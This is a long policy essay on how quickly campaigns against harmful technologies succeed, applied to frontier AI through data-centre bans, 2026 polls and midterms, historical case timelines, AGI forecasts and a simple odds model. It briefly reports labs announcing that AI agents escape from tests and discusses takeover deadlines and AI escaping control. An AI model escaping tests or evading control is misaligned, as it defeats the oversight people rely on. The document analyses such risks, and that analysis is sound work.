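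The people harmed by a data centre could also decide whether it was built, because American towns and counties control what developers build on their land. The nuclear freeze won hundreds of local votes, but local governments had no control over nuclear weapons. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a company proposed a $900 million data centre in 2025. Residents filled public meetings until it withdrew its zoning request, and then collected signatures for a permanent limit of 25 megawatts. On 3 August 2026 they were 20 valid signatures short of the 212 they needed, but two days later they handed in 50 more and qualified with 229. Three months afterwards the limit passed with more than 76% of the vote. Winning in larger jurisdictions is harder, even in the same state, and a proposal for a vote across all of Ohio failed to qualify for 2026.

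A ballot measure also settles the question of a data centre in one vote, and a building inspector can see whether anyone has broken the rule. Opponents of frontier AI development have to define a dangerous model, get a legislature to agree with the definition, find inspectors who can check it and then persuade at least one foreign government to do the same. An industry can delay or weaken the rule at each of those points. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group cited by Mother Jones, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that is exaggerated, the money could sway few voters in a village where most had already made up their minds.

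The remaining reason, and perhaps the most important, is that refusing a data centre requires little sacrifice. The town gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can still use ChatGPT, and the company looks for another site. Early restraints on CFCs also cost little, and came years before the expensive ones.

Local bans on data centres may do little to slow AI, however. National Law Review says that demand for data centres remains strong and that existing ones may become more valuable, because each ban protects their owners from new competitors. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the bans, points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of where construction might move. If that is right, the bans will relocate computing power more than reduce it.

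Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centre construction, and Ohio governor-elect Amy Acton supported one during her campaign. If large states halted construction at the same time, companies might have less computing power to train and run AI. That would slow frontier development as a side effect of a campaign that is mostly about water and electricity bills.

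### What Americans told pollsters about the pace

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of people said AI was moving too fast or companies should slow down or stop, though the questions differed.

| Pollster and dates | People asked | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of" AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
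| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should American AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep their pace or speed up in developing "powerful AI systems"? | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the United States developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
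| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same choice barely a week apart. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop or slow AI development "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes both options sound temporary and sensible. 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, which offered no such condition. Support for a complete halt therefore depends heavily on what people think would end it.

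Republicans are less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI, but many share the concern. In the four polls that Hendrix could break down by party, 41% to 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly or should slow down, compared with 64% to 82% of Democrats. In another survey, of 1,502 registered voters in September, only half thought AI was moving too fast, even though a group founded by a supporter of AI regulation had commissioned it.

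Unease about AI rose sharply before most of the campaigning. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. It reached 52% in August 2023 and was still about half in 2025. The open letter came out during this jump, but many millions of people also first used a chatbot in those months, which seems the likelier cause. Campaigners didn't have to spend decades changing public opinion on AI, as anti-smoking campaigners did on second-hand smoke.

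The harder task has been to make people care enough to act on it. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of 13 issues in the September survey of 1,502 voters. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup poll that placed them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of climate change. But Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found in January that AI, though ranked 29th of 39 issues, had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

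### AI in the midterm elections

The exit polls of 3 November seem at first to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% would oppose one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The two networks' findings may not be independent, because news organisations share exit polls. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) draws on a poll that the firm SSRS conducted for several news organisations, with tens of thousands of interviews and a margin of error of 0.6 points.

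Voters asked specifically how much data centres mattered can call them a major factor along with prices, corruption and half a dozen other things, but voters who have to pick one issue most often pick the economy. NBC also asked for the country's most important problem, but offered only six answers, and AI was not among them. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy, 33% the state of democracy and 14% immigration. Data centres probably affected votes mostly as part of voters' complaints about the cost of living.

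Politicians reacted well before the election. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2026). Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had courted data centres for years but imposed strict conditions on them in August after his Republican opponent attacked him over the issue, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the centre of AI development, but he later announced a halt to new permits. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some, and Abbott lost to Hinojosa anyway. A Washington Post study, cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found that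 candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive to strongly negative between 2024 and 2026, and that Republicans' posts were the more negative.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman helped fund it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from the AI company Anthropic.

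According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still uncalled. Comparing these win rates (59% and 85%) means little because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

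Leading the Future had its clearest success in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Afterwards, Brockman withdrew his second donation to Leading the Future, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

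It is hard to say how much AI affected any of these results. Most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, which points to a national swing against their party. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But they measured voting intentions only once, in August, and people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may then have turned against his data centres too.

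### What the new Congress inherits

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law on AI used in important decisions about people, will enter the House in January. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. Some candidates backed by that money have also departed from the industry's agenda. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

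A spokesman for Leading the Future, Jesse Hunt, replied that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He is right about the procedure. The 25 binding measures of 3 November didn't need Senate approval, but none of them regulates what a company may train. The federal bills that would do so are still in committee or have not been written.

Between January and the midterms, opposition to a nearby data centre overtook support in Politico's polling, politicians in both parties changed their positions, and local voters passed 17 full or partial bans. Over the same months, the tightest restraints on frontier development in the United States were the laboratories' own pauses and the export controls on Anthropic's models, both of which could end without a vote.

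## What took the time in these cases

The table gives the four dates for each campaign. Local opponents of data centres have no row because no official warning prompted their campaigns.

| Campaign | Authoritative warning | First binding rule | Main restraint | First measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, United States | January 1964 | July 1965 | November 1998 | 1973 |
| Climate, worldwide | June 1988 | February 2005 | None yet | About 2015, when growth in emissions slowed |
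| Recombinant DNA, United States | July 1974 | June 1976 | June 1976 | July 1974 |
| Ozone layer | September 1976 | March 1978 | September 1987 | About 1994 |
| Nuclear freeze | April 1980 | December 1982 | December 1987 | 1986 |
| Frontier AI, European Union | November 2023 | August 2025 | None yet | None yet |
| Frontier AI, American states | November 2023 | January 2026 | None yet | None yet |

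In every case except climate, the first binding rule came between 18 and 32 months after the warning. Those rules were mostly narrow. The spray-can ban covered one use of CFCs in one country, and Congress withheld money for the MX missile only temporarily. The first binding rules on frontier AI took 21 months in Europe and 26 in California, so campaigners on AI have so far moved at the usual speed.

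The cases differ much more in how long the main restraint took to follow the first rule. For the biologists, the first rule was also the main restraint. The main restraint came five years after the first rule for nuclear missiles, nine and a half years after it for CFCs and 33 years after it for cigarettes. By December 2026 the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models had applied for 16 months and California's law for 11, too short a time to call either campaign slow.

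### Six parts of the delay

The time from a warning to a measurable result has six parts, and each has been short in some cases and long in others.

| Part | A quick case | A slow case | Frontier AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the evidence | Recombinant DNA: 3 years from the first alarm to the public warning, with no harm observed | Tobacco: 14 years from the first solid studies to the official report | Strong on hacking and escapes, disputed on loss of control |
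| Winning attention | Ozone: a manufacturer dropped CFC sprays within about a year of the first paper | Tobacco: the public hardly noticed the Surgeon General's statements of 1957 and 1959 | Most people are worried, but few vote on it |
| Building organisations | Nuclear freeze: 26 months from the proposal to a million marchers | Climate: too little grassroots pressure in 2010, 22 years after the warning | Lobby groups, union allies and election funds, but crowds in the hundreds |
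| Passing a rule | EU Omnibus: 8 months | Tobacco: 45 years from officials' first refusal to FDA authority | Disclosure laws in three states and safety duties in the EU, but no limits on training |
| Surviving lawsuits and repeal | Ozone: members tightened the treaty within 3 years | Tobacco: more than 300 lawsuits by 1988 without a payment | Barely begun |
| Taking effect | Recombinant DNA: at once | Ozone: 79 years from the treaty to the projected closing of the Antarctic hole | No measured fall in any harm |

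Some of these parts have to happen in order. A company cannot challenge a law that does not exist yet, and chlorine in the atmosphere cannot fall until factories stop making CFCs. Other parts overlapped. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places eight years before the first major study linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The freeze campaigners used the same petitions to recruit volunteers and win attention.

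Because the parts of these efforts overlap, speeding one up may save no time. Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and a project finishes sooner only if a step on that path gets faster. After 1964, better proof that smoking causes lung cancer would probably have done little to hasten the tobacco settlement. The campaign lacked a way to make the companies pay until it had their internal documents and plaintiffs who had not chosen to smoke. The phase-out of CFCs in refrigerators depended on substitutes, and DuPont had cut back its search for them.

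Evidence was often available long before anyone acted on it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain banned the last kind of asbestos in 1999. The agency explains that prevention has definite costs, which usually fall soon and on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and usually come later. It acknowledges that many of its case studies are by people who took part in the events. Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the one on CFCs. Someone who raised an alarm may remember it as clearer than it seemed to officials at the time.

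AI campaigners have already got past some of the obstacles that delayed earlier movements. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced that AI agents escape from tests, so campaigners did not have to wait 30 years for leaked papers to reveal it. Most of the public already thinks AI is moving too fast, and drafts of stricter laws include shutdown powers and compulsory audits. But campaigners have not built a mass organisation or won a rule that limits what companies may train, and no court has yet ruled on the main AI laws.

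Movements may not need to win over the public. The Sentience Institute, which studies past movements for lessons it can apply to farmed animals and artificial minds, compared its own case studies with several by other researchers. It found that legislatures sometimes changed the law without public support, and that movements did better when credible professionals argued for change before a mass campaign began. For example, Members of Parliament led the British campaign against the slave trade, and broad public pressure came later. AI safety advocates have followed the same order, though mostly without planning to. The comparison is weak evidence because it covered few movements and the author scored each one himself.

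### Evidence from larger groups of campaigns

The most quoted estimate of how long a campaign takes comes from the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises charitable donors. *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) examined ten major American policy victories of the past century, from votes for women to gun rights. On average, each came after at least 40 smaller wins over about 25 years. A shorter web version gives 25 to 30 years.

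They counted the years from the founding of a leading organisation, or a similar starting point, to a major federal victory.

| Movement | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing reform | 2007 | 2018 | 11 |
| Marriage equality | 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
| Disability rights | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |
| Legal abortion | 1955 | 1973 | 18 |
| Social Security | 1930 | 1950 | 20 |
| Clean water | 1951 | 1972 | 21 |
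| Women's suffrage | 1890 | 1920 | 30 |
| Gun rights | 1977 | 2008 | 31 |
| Abortion restriction | 1974 | 2022 | 48 |
| Marijuana | 1970 | 2022 | 52 |

The campaigns took a mean of 26 years, but two very long ones raise the average, and the median is between 20 and 21. The figures also depend heavily on the choice of dates. Marriage equality took 12 years from the start of the group Freedom to Marry, but 22 from the first favourable court ruling, in Hawaii in 1993. The count for gun rights starts in 1977, although the National Rifle Association was founded in 1871. The marijuana campaign is counted as won when a president supported decriminalisation, although that support did not change the law.

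A more serious limit is that all ten campaigns won, so the study cannot show how often 25 years of work ends in defeat. The study also discusses a campaign outside the ten that had not yet won nationally. Two hundred fast-food workers in New York walked out for a $15 minimum wage in 2012. Just over a decade later, 14 states had adopted that wage or scheduled it, but the federal minimum was still $7.25. The state AI laws might likewise not lead to a federal one. One of the study's authors directed Freedom to Marry's national campaign, and he and his colleagues were trying to persuade donors to fund long campaigns.

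Movements against governments have often succeeded much faster. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports on a study by Ilker Kalin and colleagues of 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013 that sought to change a regime, expel an occupier or win self-determination. Within a year of launch, 30% of the nonviolent campaigns and 9% of the violent ones had succeeded, rising to 51% and 13% within three years. Campaigns with many participants were more likely to win quickly, as were those with support from a major power.

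These results don't mean that half of all peaceful campaigns on AI would win in three years. A dictator can fall in a week if soldiers stop obeying orders, but a safety rule needs a working government to write it and enforce it for years. Kalin also counts time only from a campaign's launch. He suggests that activists may do better to build a broad base before they take visible action, and his count leaves out any years they spend doing so. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy varied greatly between 1900 and 2019, so success rates from 1945 to 2013 may not hold now.

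The sociologist William Gamson, who wanted to include failures, used a medium time span of 15 years. *Social Movements and Public Policy* (Meyer, 2003) describes how he judged the results of 53 American groups that sought influence between 1800 and 1945, following each for 15 years after its challenge peaked. Meyer thinks protest and policy influence each other too continuously for a single end date to capture. Between 1965 and 1972, for instance, the Vietnam War draft swelled the protests against the war. The government responded with a draft lottery and then ended the draft, so the movement lost many of its recruits.

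### How long governments take to agree

Some AI strategies depend on a treaty, and there are better statistics on trade agreements than on treaties that restrain an industry. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) analysed 88 regional trade agreements made between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks lasted 28 months on average, and longer when more countries took part. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* finds the same pattern in world trade talks. In 1947, 23 countries took six to eight months to cut 45,000 tariffs. The Doha Round, with more than 150 members, had lasted ten years with no end in sight at the time of the comparison.

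In trade talks, unlike talks about a dangerous technology, each side usually expects to gain from a deal. Two rivals can take longer to agree than many partners. The INF Treaty had only two parties, but it was signed six years after Reagan's first offer. It then came into force in six months, while the Kyoto Protocol, which needed 55 ratifications, took more than seven years. An AI treaty between the United States and China might therefore take a long time to negotiate but come into force soon after signing.

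### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out his theory of policy windows in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US federal government's agenda. He divided policymaking into three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials notice some problems and ignore others. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream includes elections, changes in the national mood and officials' willingness to act. A window opens when the three streams come together, and major change is possible only while it stays open.

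Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that attention jumps from one problem to another, while a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. Specialists test it on one another and reduce its cost until officials find it acceptable. Advocates therefore have to prepare a proposal before anyone wants it, then wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon thought that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists reasons they close, including that a crisis passes or a problem seems to have been fixed.

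Kingdon's theory contradicts the textbook sequence, in which a government finds a problem, considers the options and picks one. The EU's AI Act is evidence for his theory, because national governments were drafting rules for general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT made the problem widely obvious.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the name of their theory from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave most subjects to small communities of officials, interest groups and experts (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. It rests on a simple, attractive image of the subject, as when nuclear power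 stood for progress and technical skill.

A policy monopoly normally counteracts pressure for change. Sometimes the issue's public image changes, as it did when opponents associated nuclear power with danger. People who had stayed out of the argument then feel entitled to join it, and each new participant draws in others. Congress takes up the issue and makes a large change, creating institutions that last after attention has moved on.

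In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. By that standard, AI is not yet ready for a similar burst of legislation and spending, because it has had the press coverage but hardly any voters call it the most important issue.

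Kingdon sees quiet periods as time for specialists to prepare, while Baumgartner and Jones see them as times when established interests successfully resist change. Baumgartner and Jones compare a burst of change to a landslide on a sandpile, which either a slow trickle of grains or a heavy blow can set off. On their theory, years of small pressure may bring a policy down or may have nothing to do with its fall.

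### Whether the quiet decades were idle

Tobacco had the longest quiet period of these cases. Four campaigns did the most to bring about restraints between 1964 and 1998: the label law (18 months), Banzhaf's free airtime (about a year), the Cipollone lawsuit, which failed but made documents public (ten years), and the states' litigation (four and a half years). Together they took 17 of the 35 years, or about 21 with the first clean-air laws of the 1970s. This count is rough and somewhat understates the work done in the remaining years. For example, research on nicotine dependence in the 1970s later undermined the claim that smokers chose freely. Still, in more than ten of the 35 years, little happened that the settlement depended on.

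In the ozone case, some of the quiet years were essential. Farman's team could recognise the hole in 1985 only because the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone for decades when nobody expected anything dramatic. But the seven years after the spray-can ban were partly wasted, because a rule in 1980 that made CFCs scarcer would have given DuPont a reason to keep looking for substitutes.

Marriage equality fits both theories best. Advocates won their first lasting statewide victory, in Massachusetts, ten years after the Hawaii ruling. Opponents won 30 statewide votes in a row until 2012. After losing a vote in California in 2008, the movement changed its argument from the legal benefits of marriage to love and commitment. By June 2015, 37 states allowed same-sex couples to marry. The campaign needed its early years to learn which argument worked, though it might have learned sooner by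 testing arguments earlier.

The nuclear freeze and recombinant DNA cases show that a burst doesn't always need decades of buildup. Forsberg's campaign filled Central Park in just over two years, but it could use churches and unions that other people had spent generations building. The biologists had no quiet period because they held the policy monopoly in their own field and happened to want the restraint. That monopoly also helped them keep control, and Congress never passed a law on gene splicing.

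Social Change Lab concludes in its summary for the Commons Library that factors mostly outside a movement's control, including supportive elites and luck, strongly influence whether protest succeeds. This is a reason for caution about crediting preparation. The summary leaves open what groups should do in the years when they get little attention. *With age comes wisdom* suggests one answer, arguing that campaigns with diverse members need time to build trust and a shared identity before their diversity becomes a strength.

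Missing a window can delay reform for years. Meyer observes that a failed attempt at reform can strengthen the existing arrangement, and gives President Clinton's health plan as an example. Congress dropped that plan in 1994 and did not pass a comparable law for 16 years. The wait was 11 years after the McCain tobacco bill failed in 1998, and 12 years after the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010. A later bill passed in all three cases, so these waits understate how long a failure can delay reform. State legislatures can recover faster, as California did when it enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

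Both theories are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, says that Kingdon's approach is popular because its concepts are flexible, but that this flexibility is also its weakness and most scholars apply the approach superficially. Once a law has passed, it is easy to find a window that preceded it. A proper test would also need quiet periods that led to no change, which case studies of famous victories leave out.

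The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a test case that did not lead to a victory. It made the problem suddenly visible, and members of Congress had bills ready within two days, but Trump and the House leadership did not want new rules. The voluntary accord in September may also have made the problem look partly fixed. In Kingdon's terms, the new Congress changes the politics in January, but only in one branch of government.

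AI proposals also become outdated faster between chances to pass them than tobacco proposals did. In 2009 Congress could reuse language from the McCain bill because cigarettes had hardly changed in 11 years. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was still useful when the Kill Switch Act revived it, but SB 1047's compute threshold is a less reliable indicator of danger than it was in 2024.

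## The odds that a campaign finishes in time

A campaign can keep its demands up to date and still win too late. How likely that is depends on how long campaigns take and how soon powerful AI arrives. Published forecasts for powerful AI range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that its developer would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI to write software. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought this as likely as not, had moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague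 Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These gave similar dates, and the three researchers' own forecasts became only slightly earlier.

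*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the group's forecasts forward sharply five days after METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

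This update relies heavily on the group's estimate, based on METR's findings, that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. METR said it would not be surprised if total progress, including the part not due to AI, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

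Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. Naam calls the group's forecasts badly misleading, for the same reasons he criticizes METR's chart. Others close to the industry have also moved their forecasts earlier. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 from 50% to 65%. There is no agreed definition of AGI.

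Metaculus, a website that pools the public's predictions, uses a demanding definition of general AI that includes passing a long test against human judges and assembling a model car. Its median forecast for when AI will meet that definition was July 2033 early in 2026, according to Wesney (2026) in *Futures of Intelligence*, and October 2032 by late July, according to Metaculus's own list of questions. Its median for "weakly general AI", which involves no physical work, moved later, from February 2028 to August 2028.

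Academic researchers expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

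The institute had not asked that question before, so there is no earlier median to compare. It did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports results from the research group AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The same researchers put the full automation of every occupation at 2098, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The latest answers also predate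 any developments in 2025 and 2026.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The institute's panel also underestimated progress. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes. These were short-range predictions about tests, though, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that all had moved their dates earlier and none was especially reliable.

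### The deadline may come before powerful AI

None of these dates is necessarily a campaign's deadline. In a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That could be years before an AI controls anything. He gave three examples:

- A company has a dangerous AI safely contained, but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them to stop.
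- Weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them becomes too strong.
- AI tools for persuasion damage public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

The case about money is the most relevant to movements. In it, Kokotajlo imagined campaigners wishing they had built a movement while their opponents were weaker. There is some sign in 2026 that those opponents are getting stronger, since AI investors and executives now finance a large election fund. But public opposition to the industry has grown too, so it is hard to argue that this deadline has already passed.

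Lifland and his co-authors write in the November forecast that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. An American freeze adopted after that would restrain only the United States, so theft is another way a campaign could run out of time.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return only makes sense for a given kind of intervention. How late a falling ball can be caught depends on the strength of the net. Similarly, a published model can't be recalled, but a law requiring audits of the next one could still work. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the point of no return for a particular group with its current influence. He had also allowed that influence might decline over several years, or might already be declining. The objection still matters in practice because campaigns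 with different demands can face different deadlines.

### An illustration

The model below is only an illustration, since nobody knows the numbers it needs. Suppose a campaign's success and its deadline each arrive at a constant rate, so that the chance of either coming in the next month stays the same however long everyone has waited. Let the median wait be $m$ years for success and $a$ years for the deadline. An event with a median wait of $m$ years has a rate of $\ln 2/m$ per year, and the chance that the campaign comes first is its share of the combined rate:

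$$P = \frac{\ln 2/m}{\ln 2/m + \ln 2/a} = \frac{a}{a+m}$$

The table compares two campaigns, one with a median length of 25 years and one with a median of five. Twenty-five years is the usual average for big American policy victories, and five is about how long the states' lawsuits against the tobacco companies took. The forecast dates are the deadlines, and the count starts in 2026.

| Years to the deadline ($a$) | Forecast with a similar date | 25-year campaign | 5-year campaign |
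|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Futures Project, November: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | 4% | 17% |
| 4 | Lifland, April: Automated Coder in 2030 | 14% | 44% |
| 6 | Metaculus, July: general AI in 2032 | 19% | 55% |
| 16 | AI Impacts survey: machines better at every task by 2042 | 39% | 76% |
| 24 | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI by 2050, if it comes this century | 49% | 83% |

The odds depend only on the ratio of $m$ to $a$, so halving the length of a campaign helps as much as doubling the time available. If influence runs out two years before the forecast date, as Kokotajlo thinks it might, the odds in the four-year row fall to 7% and 29%, while those in the 24-year row hardly change.

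The assumption of a constant rate has a modest effect on these odds. If the deadline were certain to fall exactly four years from now, the five-year campaign would have a 43% chance instead of 44%, and the 25-year campaign 10% instead of 14%.

Someone who is unsure which forecast to believe should average the campaign's chances under each forecast, not the forecast dates. Giving equal weight to waits of one year and 24 years puts the five-year campaign's chance of finishing in time at about 50%. Putting the average wait of 12.5 years into the formula would give 71%, which is much too high. Mowshowitz similarly thinks it is a bad plan to need more time than 2027 allows, or to have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

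A guaranteed delay improves the odds. Suppose something ensures that the deadline cannot arrive for $d$ years, after which the race proceeds as before. The campaign loses only if it fails to win during the delay, which has probability $2^{-d/m}$, and then loses the ordinary race:

$$P = 1 - 2^{-d/m} \times \frac{m}{a+m}$$

Delaying a four-year deadline by two years raises the five-year campaign's chance of finishing in time from 44% to 58%, but the 25-year campaign's chance only from 14% to 18%. To reach even odds, the five-year campaign needs a delay of about nine months, and the 25-year campaign needs nearly 20 years. A delay therefore mainly helps campaigns that are already fairly quick, unless it is very long.

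Most campaigns have to finish one stage before starting another. If the 25-year campaign consists of two equal stages, one after the other, with the same average total length, its chance of beating a four-year deadline is

$$P = \left(\frac{4}{4+12.5}\right)^2 \approx 6\%$$

Splitting the 25-year campaign into two stages cuts its chance from 14% to 6%, because it then needs two early strokes of luck instead of one. Gradual strategies are especially exposed to this problem because they have many stages. Splitting a five-year campaign in two lowers its chance less, from 44% to 38%. The deadline may have stages too, since an AI that takes over research would probably come before one that escapes control. Splitting the deadline into two equal stages, with each campaign left whole, raises the five-year campaign's chance from 44% to 49% but leaves the 25-year campaign's at about 14%.

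### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every campaign would eventually win, but many never do. If a third of campaigns like these would fail no matter how long they had, every percentage in the table should be a third lower.

It also treats the two waits as independent, but faster AI may produce more incidents, and incidents can speed up politics. If AI progress and campaigns both moved twice as fast, the odds would not change. The evidence for this effect is mixed, and the response to the Hugging Face breach was limited. In August the AI Futures Project called its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest predictive error, because attention had not risen in the survey it was tracking. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argued that governments and laboratory staff had taken the breach seriously, while most of the public had ignored it or dismissed it as hype.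 If so, incidents may help campaigners working as insiders more than those trying to build a mass movement.

Campaigns can also delay the deadline. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so OpenAI's pauses, or a law restricting training, could make the real dates later than the forecast ones. A measure that doubled a four-year wait to eight years would raise the five-year campaign's chance of winning its larger demand from 44% to 62%, and the 25-year campaign's from 14% to 24%.

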